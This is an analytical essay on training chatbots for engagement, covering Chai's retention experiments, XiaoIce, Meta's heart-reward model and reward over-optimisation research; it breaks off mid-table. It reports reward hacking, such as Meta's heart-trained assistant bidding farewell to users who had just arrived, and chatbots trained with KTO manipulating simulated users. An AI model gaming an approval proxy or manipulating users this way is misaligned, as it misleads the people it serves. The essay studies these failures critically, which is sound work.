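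Mean conversation length was awkward to measure because a few very long chats could swing the average. On 25 October 2022 the app hosted 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 per cent had more than 500 and 0.1 per cent had more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This makes the average steadier but excludes the heaviest use. If a better chatbot stretches a conversation from 90 messages to 110, that conversation is no longer counted, which may lower the average.

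The quick tests gave estimates of what each design choice was worth:

| Change | Effect on mean conversation length |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training data for the reward model | +11.4 percentage points |
| Ten times as many weights in the reward model | +5.0 percentage points |
| 8 candidate replies instead of 4 | +6.9% |
| 16 candidate replies instead of 4 | +13.6% |
| One second of added delay | −3.0% |
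| Two seconds of added delay | −6.1% |

More data helped more than a larger reward model. Trained on 24 million examples, the smallest GPT-2 made conversations about 50 per cent longer than they were with no reward model. However, about 14 percentage points of that gain came from changing the classifier's input partway through the series. Raising the number of weights from 774 million to 1.5 billion made no difference.

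Generating more candidate replies also helped, but doubling the number doubles the cost, and a two-second wait would cancel most of the gain from going from four candidates to eight. The team stayed with four for its later experiments. According to the blog post, 32 candidates made the app too slow even to test.

Star ratings worked less well as a training signal. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars raised conversation length by 8.7 per cent, and one that predicted at least three stars raised it by 9.8 per cent. A model that predicted four stars raised it by 1.2 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the ones users rated highest.

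The reward model also worked with a chatbot it had not been built around. Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J, produced conversations 16.4 per cent longer than those of Chai's usual chatbot, and 54.3 per cent longer with the reward model added. But the same small reward model lengthened the usual chatbot's conversations by 28.0 per cent in one experiment and 36.9 per cent in another, a bigger difference than the stated margins of error explain. Irvine and colleagues warn that the mix of users changed with the time of day and the time of year, so small differences between separate experiments don't mean much.

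### Longer chats or returning users

The most important test compared three small reward models over thirty days. The first predicted whether the user would continue, the second whether the user would not retry, and the third whether the user would continue without retrying. A control group used the same chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicts that | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
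|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The model that predicted continuation did best on both quick measures, lengthening conversations the most and cutting retries slightly more than even the model trained to avoid them. But it improved retention the least. The model trained to avoid retries raised retention twice as much, though it barely lengthened conversations.

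Conversation length and retention are both meant as proxies for engagement, but here they rank the same systems differently, though the evidence isn't overwhelming. If the ± figures are standard errors, the retention gap between the first two models is about two standard errors, which would be fairly unusual by chance. The gap between the retry model and the combined one is less than one standard error, so adding continuation to the label may have contributed little.

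Chai's usual procedure would have missed this, because the company gave a reward model a thirty-day test only if it beat the previous best on conversation length, and a gain of 3.6 per cent would have fallen far short. The paper's abstract also obscures the mismatch between conversation length and retention. It presents a 70 per cent increase in conversation length as translating into a retention gain of more than 30 per cent, but the model that achieved the 30.3 per cent retention gain had lengthened conversations by only 16.8 per cent.

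Irvine and colleagues don't explain why the measures diverged. One possibility is that the continuation label rewards anything that makes people type again, including questions, cliffhangers and the kind of provocation that Pang and colleagues found with BlenderBot, while a retry is a user's judgement of one particular reply. Another is that a satisfying chat comes to a natural end and leaves the user wanting another the next day. Testing either idea would require reading the replies that each reward model scored highly, and the paper has no such analysis.

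Retention is probably the better of the two measures, because users have to decide to come back the next week, whereas they can keep chatting without making a new decision. But retention doesn't show that the app is good for anyone. A lonely user who returns compulsively counts the same as one who returns because the stories are fun. The study doesn't measure users' wellbeing, and it treats engagement as the goal from the outset.

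The retention gains are also reported only in relative terms. If, without a reward model, 10 per cent of new users were still active after thirty days, a gain of 30.3 per cent would raise that share to about 13 per cent. A starting share of 2 per cent would rise to only about 2.6 per cent. Irvine and colleagues explain that the platform's growth and interface changes make absolute figures hard to compare over time, but without a baseline nobody outside the company can tell how many more users stayed because of the reward model.

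The published paper is also unfinished. It gives the improvement from setting K at 2 as "X%" and the size of a dataset as "X M samples", and one passage contains a reminder to add a line explaining a result. These gaps don't affect the thirty-day table, but because of them readers can't check some of the choices that led to it.

### XiaoIce and conversation turns per session

Microsoft had made conversation length an explicit target years earlier with XiaoIce, a social chatbot it launched in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average number of conversation turns per session, the team's measure of success, rose from 5 for the first version to 23 by 2018, and gives a figure of 9 for conversations between people. XiaoIce ranked candidate replies during conversations, while engineers improved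 its parts by trial and error and used A/B tests to decide which changes to keep. The team automatically rated XiaoIce's comments on users' photos by how often users had followed them up, much as Chai later did with replies.

Zhou and colleagues knew that turns per session could be a misleading target. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can extend the current session, but people don't return to a chatbot that keeps doing this. A skill that quickly turns on the lights or finds a song shortens the session but gives people a reason to come back. The team therefore averaged turns per session over one to six months, so that short-lived tricks would count for less. This helps only if annoyed users return for short sessions. Those who leave for good add no more sessions to the average, so the team also tracked the number of active users. When they tested a module for recognising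 users' emotions on the social network Weibo, turns per session did not change significantly, while active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. The rise probably had other causes as well.

The longest text conversation with XiaoIce that Zhou and colleagues found lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. They listed it among the signs that XiaoIce was succeeding at long-term relationships. But they also recognized that more turns were not always better, and set a 30-minute timeout on each session to protect users' health.

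### What Chai has published since

Chai kept using the 2023 reward model in at least some of its next experiments. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined three chatbots, with 6 to 13 billion weights each, by picking one at random to write each reply. Each chatbot used the earlier reward model to choose among its own candidate replies. In thirty-day A/B tests, the blend beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on retention and time spent. The small models had also had extra training on conversations, so the tests don't isolate the effect of blending.

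Chai's goal also changed with this paper. In 2023 the real goal was retention, and conversation length was a quick substitute for it. Lu and colleagues instead call engagement, defined as average time spent per visiting user, "the main objective function", and warn that retention may not match what the company cares about. They give no evidence that time spent is closer to what users care about.

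Chai no longer relies only on choosing among finished replies. Its *Applied Research* page lists direct preference optimisation, which changes the chatbot's weights using pairs of better and worse replies, alongside reward models and best-of-N. The page names engagement and monetisation as the metrics that rise when the AI improves. Chai's *AI Post Training* announcement describes sustained reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, more than 250 times as many as the chatbot in the 2023 study. The announcement doesn't specify the reward, but the same page links to a talk by a Chai researcher about optimising the company's RLHF models for retention.

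*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) describes a separate system for safeguarding content, and Chai (2026) announced safeguards on suicide and self-harm in a press release. A filter can block a dangerous reply, but it doesn't change how the reward model scores the remaining replies.

Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, told Latent Space, a technology podcast and newsletter, that thirty-day retention tests were "insanely slow" and that the company had cut the feedback loop to about three hours. The company can't measure thirty-day retention in three hours, so the faster loop must use a quicker signal to predict it. But in the 2023 test, the reward model that looked best on both quick signals produced the smallest gain in retention.

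## Optimising for user approval in Meta AI

Chai's three-hour loop needs a quick signal that predicts whether people will come back. Meta searched for one in the logs of Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant, and chose the heart emoji. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built a reward model that predicts hearts, trained two versions of the assistant to earn more of them, and compared both with a third version in an A/B test. The training was offline, and users tried the finished versions only in the test.

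### Why Meta chose the heart

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to leave a heart on it. Meta compared how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down on a user's first day predicted retention, which the study defined as being active 8 to 14 days later. The team used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) change with each input. They controlled for how heavily people used the assistant on that first day.

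When the share of replies a user hearted was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 1.08 times as high. The figure was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If 20 per cent of new users normally stay, the odds are 0.25, and multiplying by 1.08 gives 0.27, or a 21.3 per cent chance of staying. That is a small difference for a large step, since only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Thumbs-down was linked to retention almost as strongly as hearts (1 divided by 0.93 is 1.075), but in the opposite direction.

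These are only correlations. Cheerful people may both send hearts and come back, in which case a chatbot that draws more hearts won't necessarily keep more users. The A/B test could have settled this, but the published results cover hearts and not retention.

Meta also chose hearts because the app collects enough of them in total and because they seemed easy to read as approval. Han and colleagues admit that choosing a signal "often begins with 'vibes'", which they later check against the trained model's behaviour. Hearts proved a less clear sign of approval than they had seemed, because many of them marked the end of a conversation.

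### What a score means when hearts are rare

About 0.1 per cent of Meta AI's replies get a heart. A classifier trained on a random sample could be right 99.9 per cent of the time by never predicting one. Meta therefore built a dataset of one million replies in which 10 per cent had hearts. The reward model, called P[Love], is a version of Meta's Llama 3 language model with 8 billion weights. It takes the latest prompt, the reply and up to ten turns of conversation, and estimates the probability that the reply will get a heart.

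The resampling inflates that probability. In production the odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999. In the training data they are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. To turn a score s into the chance p of a heart in production, one has to divide the odds by 111:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{111} \times \frac{s}{1-s}$$

| P[Love] score | Chance of a heart in production |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
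| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of less than 1 per cent, not 50 per cent. This conversion assumes that Meta sampled at random within both the group with hearts and the group without.

The inflation doesn't affect best-of-N, because the reply with the highest score also has the highest real chance of a heart. But it can distort average scores, which Meta uses to compare chatbots. If one chatbot's replies all score 0.5, and another's score 0.9 half of the time and 0.01 otherwise, the first has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.455, but the second would get about four times as many hearts. Meta reports an average of 0.0221 for the version it didn't train on hearts, about 22 times the real heart rate, which suggests that it left the scores inflated.

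Hearts also rate one reply at a time, rather than comparing two. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of Anthropic's comparisons, randomly discarded one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. It predicted preferences only about 3 per cent less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. This is reassuring about single-reply ratings in general but less so about hearts, because some kinds of conversation attract far more hearts than others. In the Anthropic data, a reply to any prompt was equally likely to be the preferred one.

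That difference gives a reward model a shortcut. Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's later social chatbots, found that classifiers of user signals learned to recognise the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, or the user's mood in earlier messages, instead of judging the latest reply. P[Love] may have partly done the same. Given one reply that received a heart and one that didn't, it scores the first higher 85 per cent of the time. But the two replies come from different conversations, so some of that accuracy could come from distinguishing friendly chats from homework questions.

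P[Love] also gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team left those examples in and relied on a separate safety reward model to counteract them.

### How Meta trained the three versions

Each version started from the same Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Besides P[Love], Meta used a helpfulness reward model trained on annotators' comparisons and a safety reward model trained on annotators' judgements of harmful replies. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. P[Love] had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one (about 9 per cent of the total weight) and 0.3 in the aggressive one (about 23 per cent).

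Meta used best-of-N during training, whereas Chai used it at serving time. The policy wrote four replies to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the update made that reply more likely, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Training ran for about 10,000 steps. A single best-of-4 choice can make a reply at most four times as likely, but repeated rounds can go well past that limit.

Each reward model also had its own prompts. The helpfulness model scored replies to instructions and reasoning problems, the safety model to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and P[Love] to prompts from ordinary chats. In those chats, a charming but useless reply could earn a high reward, and only the KL penalty and the training on other prompts counteracted this.

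### What the A/B test found

Meta first checked whether P[Love] could predict the behaviour of live users. It ran ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in how often users gave hearts in that version's A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten data points, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the correlation is strong even at the low end. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show that the score stays accurate once a chatbot is trained on it.

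In the main test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unjustified refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
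| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Per million replies, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive one 1,280. The average P[Love] score had risen more than hearts did, by 18 per cent for the moderate version and 33 per cent for the aggressive one, though both figures fall within Meta's margins of error.

Those margins are probably too narrow. Meta randomly assigned users to versions but calculated the intervals as if every prompt were an independent trial. Some people send hearts often and most hardly ever do, so a few enthusiasts who land in one group can raise its total. If each user sends m prompts and the correlation between one user's reactions is ρ, the variance is larger than Meta assumed by a factor of

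$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The published interval for the moderate version runs from 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. It would include zero if the variance were 17 per cent larger, which a ρ of 0.02 would be enough to cause with ten prompts per user. The interval for the aggressive version runs from 18.7 to 37.4 per cent, and would include zero only if the variance were about nine times as large. The aggressive version's 28 per cent gain is therefore very likely real, but the moderate version's 9.7 per cent gain may not be. Nie and colleagues avoid the problem when they measure how many people use a chatbot, because they average each user's activity before comparing the groups.

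Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so the gaps between scores are more informative. If the helpfulness model's scores are on the usual scale, the moderate version's gap of 0.07 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 52 per cent of the time, and the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies about 56 per cent. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the gains in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That is roughly fair for the moderate version's helpfulness but not for the aggressive version's, and safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both.

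The clearest change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2 per cent. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which had also attracted the most hearts in the training data. Meta also found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. The study did not measure whether people who came for support were better off with a more cheerful assistant.

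### Farewells, reward hacking and over-optimisation

Both versions trained on hearts said goodbye more often than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, because people often leave one as they sign off. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and the reply with the high P[Love] score told them it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, the aggressive version answered a stream of gibberish with repeated farewells. Meta reports visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the greeting example comes from a comparison between the moderate version and the baseline.

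Reward hacking means raising the score in a way its designers did not intend. Meta wanted hearts to measure user satisfaction, but saying goodbye to a user who has just arrived raises the score without satisfying them.

Whether training over-optimises depends on how far it goes, whatever route it takes. Let S(K) be the policy's proxy score and G(K) its performance on the real goal after training has moved it a KL divergence of K from its starting point. Training over-optimises once it passes K*, the point where G stops rising, even if S is still rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition that requires G to fall.

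Reward hacking and over-optimisation can occur separately. If the moderate version was better overall despite its extra farewells, it had hacked the reward but not over-optimised. A policy can also over-optimise without hacking the reward, if it passes K* by accumulating many small errors that no one would recognise as tricks.

Whether Meta's aggressive version over-optimised depends on the choice of G. It did not over-optimise with respect to hearts, which rose with every increase in their weight. The annotator-based reward model scored both versions as less helpful than the baseline. Whether the aggressive version over-optimised with respect to satisfaction is unknown, because hearts were the study's only measure of satisfaction.

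The extra farewells probably account for few of the extra hearts. The aggressive version used "bye" in 2.8 per cent of messages, about two percentage points more than the baseline. If each of those extra messages was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would have raised the total by about 2 per cent. Most of the 28 per cent gain would then have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. The 2 per cent estimate is itself probably too high, because it assumes that people like a farewell just as much when they aren't leaving.

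### How far training can go before the real goal suffers

OpenAI researchers had measured over-optimisation three years earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model, which they called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. They used the gold model's score to measure how well the policies met the "real" goal.

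With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$G_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α measures how quickly optimisation improves the result at first, and β measures how strongly the reward model's errors worsen it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which requires about 1,400 candidates. At d = 5 the gain is back to zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than the one it started from.

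The researchers chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both led to a higher gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from the training but didn't over-optimise more.

Random noise explains part of the pattern. If a reward model's score is real quality plus unrelated noise, some replies score highly because of lucky noise. When quality and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, only half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. This would slow the gold score's rise but never make it fall, so the fall must have some other cause, such as replies unlike anything the reward model learned from.

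The 2022 study left open how the limit depends on the amount of feedback, and Aouad and colleagues have since proposed an answer. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Allowing more divergence brings more real improvement up to about log M. Beyond that, the data can't support further gains, and extra optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The team tested this with a 70-billion-weight gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak scores closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They did not test the formula on human preferences or on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

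If the formula holds, a large audience helps a company less than one might expect, because going from a million comparisons to a hundred million raises the square root of log M by only about 15 per cent. More data also narrows only one of the two gaps. It would help P[Love] learn that people like a farewell when they are leaving and not when they have just said hello, but it would not help with a false reply that people love, because the label itself is wrong.

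Collecting new feedback after each round of training can also keep a reward model accurate. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models and a simulated annotator. Over-optimisation shrank each round but never fully disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Training the reward model on all the data so far worked much better than using only the latest batch. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest, while policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

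Meta's experience with live products also suggests that reward models go out of date quickly. A reward model that Nie and colleagues trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 picked the preferred response 72.5 per cent of the time on that month's data and 57.2 per cent on the next batch, from October.

The same project provides a case of over-optimisation with real users. Nie and colleagues released a series of chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, trained mainly with reward models that were themselves trained on annotators' preferences. On prompts from users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. Yet in a week-long A/B test, engagement among people who used the chatbots fell by 2.9 per cent, and the number of people using them barely changed.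 The team now aims for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treats anything above 65 as a warning, though this rule of thumb is based on only a handful of releases.

### Comparing the remedies

Meta limited the damage by lowering the weight on hearts, which stopped the most obvious repetition but didn't remove the incentive behind it. Han and colleagues call this effective, though their own figures are less encouraging. The moderate version had about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts and a little over a quarter of its loss in helpfulness, but more than 60 per cent of its increase in farewells and all of its increase in safety violations.

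Adjusting the weights on different rewards can be an imprecise way to control what a model learns. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems correctly and for keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens. Brevity was much easier to learn, so the model learned it first, and correctness suffered. Cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a cut to 0.25 clearly weakened the model's adherence to the limit. The team then rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. With their preferred training algorithm, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

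Han and colleagues suggest something similar for hearts, though they left it untested. Instead of adding the scores together, Meta could set a floor of t for helpfulness and reward hearts only above it:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} \text{P[Love]} & \text{if helpfulness} \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a hypothetical example where both scores are on a common scale with an average of 0, an unwanted farewell scores 2.0 for hearts and −0.5 for helpfulness, while an ordinary useful reply scores 0 and 0.3. If hearts are weighted at 0.3 and helpfulness at 0.7, the farewell gets a higher total than the useful reply, 0.25 against 0.21. If a reply must score at least 0 for helpfulness to get any reward, the farewell gets none. A farewell to someone who really is leaving would still pass, because nothing about it should lower its helpfulness score.

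The floor has to apply to each reply. A common alternative is to require only that average helpfulness stays above some level. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard method, which automatically raises the weight on the constrained score while the policy breaks the requirement and lowers it once the policy complies. Engineers don't have to guess the weight, but rare failures barely change an average. If an unwanted farewell lowers helpfulness by three points and appears in 2 per cent of replies, the average drops by only 0.06. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the method also guarantees compliance only on average over the course of training, not for the final model that a company would release.

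Even a floor on each reply's helpfulness score is only as good as the helpfulness model, which is itself a proxy that a policy can learn to exploit. The evidence from mathematics may not apply either, because a program can check whether an answer is correct but not whether a reply to a lonely user is helpful. Still, a floor addresses the specific weakness in Meta's set-up, where the helpfulness model never scored the replies that were optimised for hearts.

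A stronger KL penalty looks less promising. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping the training early. For a given distance from the starting model, it brought no measurable improvement in the gold score, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. The penalty also can't tell good changes from bad ones, and some bad changes are cheap. Raising the share of messages with "bye" from p to q requires a KL divergence of at least

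$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

With p at 0.0072 and q at 0.028, that comes to about 0.017. A single best-of-4 choice uses up to 0.636. A penalty strict enough to prevent the farewells would therefore also prevent nearly everything the training was meant to achieve.

Engineers can also stop training at a chosen score. In one version, described in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), researchers train several policies, find the reward-model score at which the gold score starts to fall for each, and then train new policies only up to the lowest of those scores. A real product has no gold model, so the company would need A/B tests with a better measure than hearts. Watching the reward model's own score is not enough because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, quality may begin to fall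 before that score levels off.

A direct rule may be the simplest fix for a known trick, though engineers can't write one for a trick they haven't noticed. Nie and colleagues removed overused phrases from their training data and prompts, which cut such phrases by 60 per cent in live chats. They had found that correcting the reward model alone doesn't always work. When they hid all emoji from the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The aggressive version's repeated goodbyes may have had a similar cause, with each "bye" making the next more likely.

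The remaining option is to use P[Love] to screen new versions before release, but not to train on it. Meta's data support this option best, because the 0.95 correlation came from chatbots that Meta hadn't trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues recommend such screening alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, since P[Love] mostly measures positive tone. Meta would give up most of the 28 per cent gain in hearts, which matters only if hearts are valuable in themselves.

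After the twelfth version of their social chatbots failed, Nie and colleagues used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting only as extra scores when ranking sample replies. The chatbot then learned to imitate the best replies. This still trains it on user signals, but more weakly, and annotators' preferences remain the main guide.

Screening can also become optimisation. If engineers build twenty candidates and always release the one with the highest P[Love] score, they are running best-of-20 on whole chatbots, and the errors can add up over many releases. A second measure that is not used to choose the release can expose this. Nie and colleagues had one for their twelfth version. Its replies won 70.7 per cent of the reward model's comparisons on prompts from users, but only 43.7 per cent on conversations from internal testing.

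## Learning from users without a separate reward model

Meta trained a reward model on users' heart reactions before it trained its chatbot. Other methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on what users click or write. This removes one model that could make mistakes, but misleading reactions then affect the chatbot directly, and engineers have no reward model to inspect before training it.

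### Training on single thumbs

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a model offline on logged replies, each labelled only "desirable" or "undesirable". It is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and usually feel losses more strongly.

The method relies on a property of the usual RLHF objective. If r is the reward and β sets the KL penalty, the best possible policy is

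$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all replies to prompt x add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A policy's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every reply, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares two replies to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. KTO has only one reply, and compares it with the policy's average reply instead. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's current probability and its starting one, and let z₀ be the average of ℓ over the policy's own replies, which is the KL divergence from the starting model. *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, writes the loss as

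$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \left[1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))\right] & \text{after a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0)) & \text{after a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry model's S-shaped curve, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off.

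Suppose one user gives a thumbs-up to an explanation of compound interest, and another gives a thumbs-down to a wedding toast. The starting model gave these replies probabilities of 1 and 2 per cent, respectively. (Real replies are far less likely, but only the ratios matter.) With β and both weights at 1, each loss starts at 0.5, and training raises the explanation's probability as strongly as it lowers the toast's. If the explanation reaches 3 per cent, the toast falls to 1 per cent, and z₀ is now 0.1, the losses are 0.27 and 0.31. Training used these two ratings without anyone comparing two replies to the same request.

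The push weakens as the explanation becomes more likely. If the explanation reached 20 per cent, the push would be about a fifth of its original strength. It would be just as weak if other training had cut the explanation to a twentieth of its starting probability. This limits the damage from a mistaken thumbs-up, but it also means that a correct one has little effect under KTO if it goes against everything else in the data. A thumbs-down only lowers the probability of the toast and doesn't determine which other toasts should become more likely.

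In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion weights, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO. It could do so with up to 90 per cent fewer desirable examples, which matters when users rarely give praise. But the main comparison used existing preference datasets and split each pair into one good and one bad reply. Liu, Zhang and Choi got mixed results when they applied KTO to reactions from real chats.

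KTO also keeps some of the problems of a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a type of prompt puts users in a bad mood, z₀ doesn't correct for their lower ratings, because it measures how far the policy has moved, not how generous users are. KTO doesn't remove the incentive to win approval by harmful means either. In experiments, chatbots trained with it learned to manipulate some simulated users.

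### Rewrites guided by the user's correction

KTO learns only from a label, so it doesn't use any reasons that users give in follow-up messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways Meta researchers used such messages to train models, both with logged chats from WildChat.

In one method, a language model finds follow-ups that retry a request with feedback, such as "make them creative" after a list of ideas for a summer camp. It classifies 26.5 per cent of all user messages this way. The chatbot rewrites its earlier reply to reflect the feedback, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The training prompt also includes a short summary of what the user tends to like, drawn from their past chats.

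The other method covers requests that received no feedback. The chatbot writes 64 replies, a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scores each one using the user's summary, and DPO trains the chatbot on the best and worst replies.

Both methods use a reward model, though only the second learns directly from its scores. The rewriting method uses the user's words to guide each rewrite, then discards any rewrite that Athene, a reward model trained on other people's preferences, scores below the original. It also applies further filters based on Athene's scores. Rewriting improved the chatbot by more than 20 percentage points on the team's main test with this filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it.

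The starting chatbot was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The main test used the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model compared the chatbot's new replies with ChatGPT's original ones.

| Training | Wins on fit to the user | Wins on following instructions | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
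| Rewards that ignore the user's history | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Rewards that use the user's history | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Rewrites guided by user feedback raised the overall win rate by 19.5 points, but rewrites made without the feedback raised it by 13.8. About 70 per cent of the gain therefore didn't depend on what users had written. When the chatbot also received a summary of the user's preferences at serving time, guided rewrites reached a win rate of 54.9 per cent.

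On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test with no user history, the benefit of training on users' messages nearly disappeared. The chatbot scored 35.2 per cent when trained on guided rewrites and 34.7 per cent when trained on unguided ones. With rewards, it scored 77.9 per cent when they took the history into account and 77.0 per cent when they did not. This suggests that the users' messages mostly taught the chatbot to suit particular people and did little to make it better for everyone.

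Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to judge 50 replies each. These judges preferred the two trained chatbots to the original in 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of comparisons. This supports the finding that training improved the chatbot overall, but because the comparison was with the original, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the team replaced it with new replies from Llama but kept the users' messages. A user's complaint in the training data may therefore be about a fault that the new reply doesn't have.

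### Learning from hindsight

The rewriting method has to generate a whole new reply, which may change things the user never mentioned. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this by going back over the original reply one token at a time. They give the chatbot the same conversation again, this time with the user's next message inserted as a hint, and calculate how likely it would now be to write each token of its original reply. For each token $y_i$, the learning signal is

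$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before that token. Tokens that become more likely with the hint get a positive signal, and tokens that become less likely get a negative one. The policy then learns to behave, without the hint, as it would have behaved with it. The method is called self-distillation because the same model is both teacher and student.

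In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Signal |
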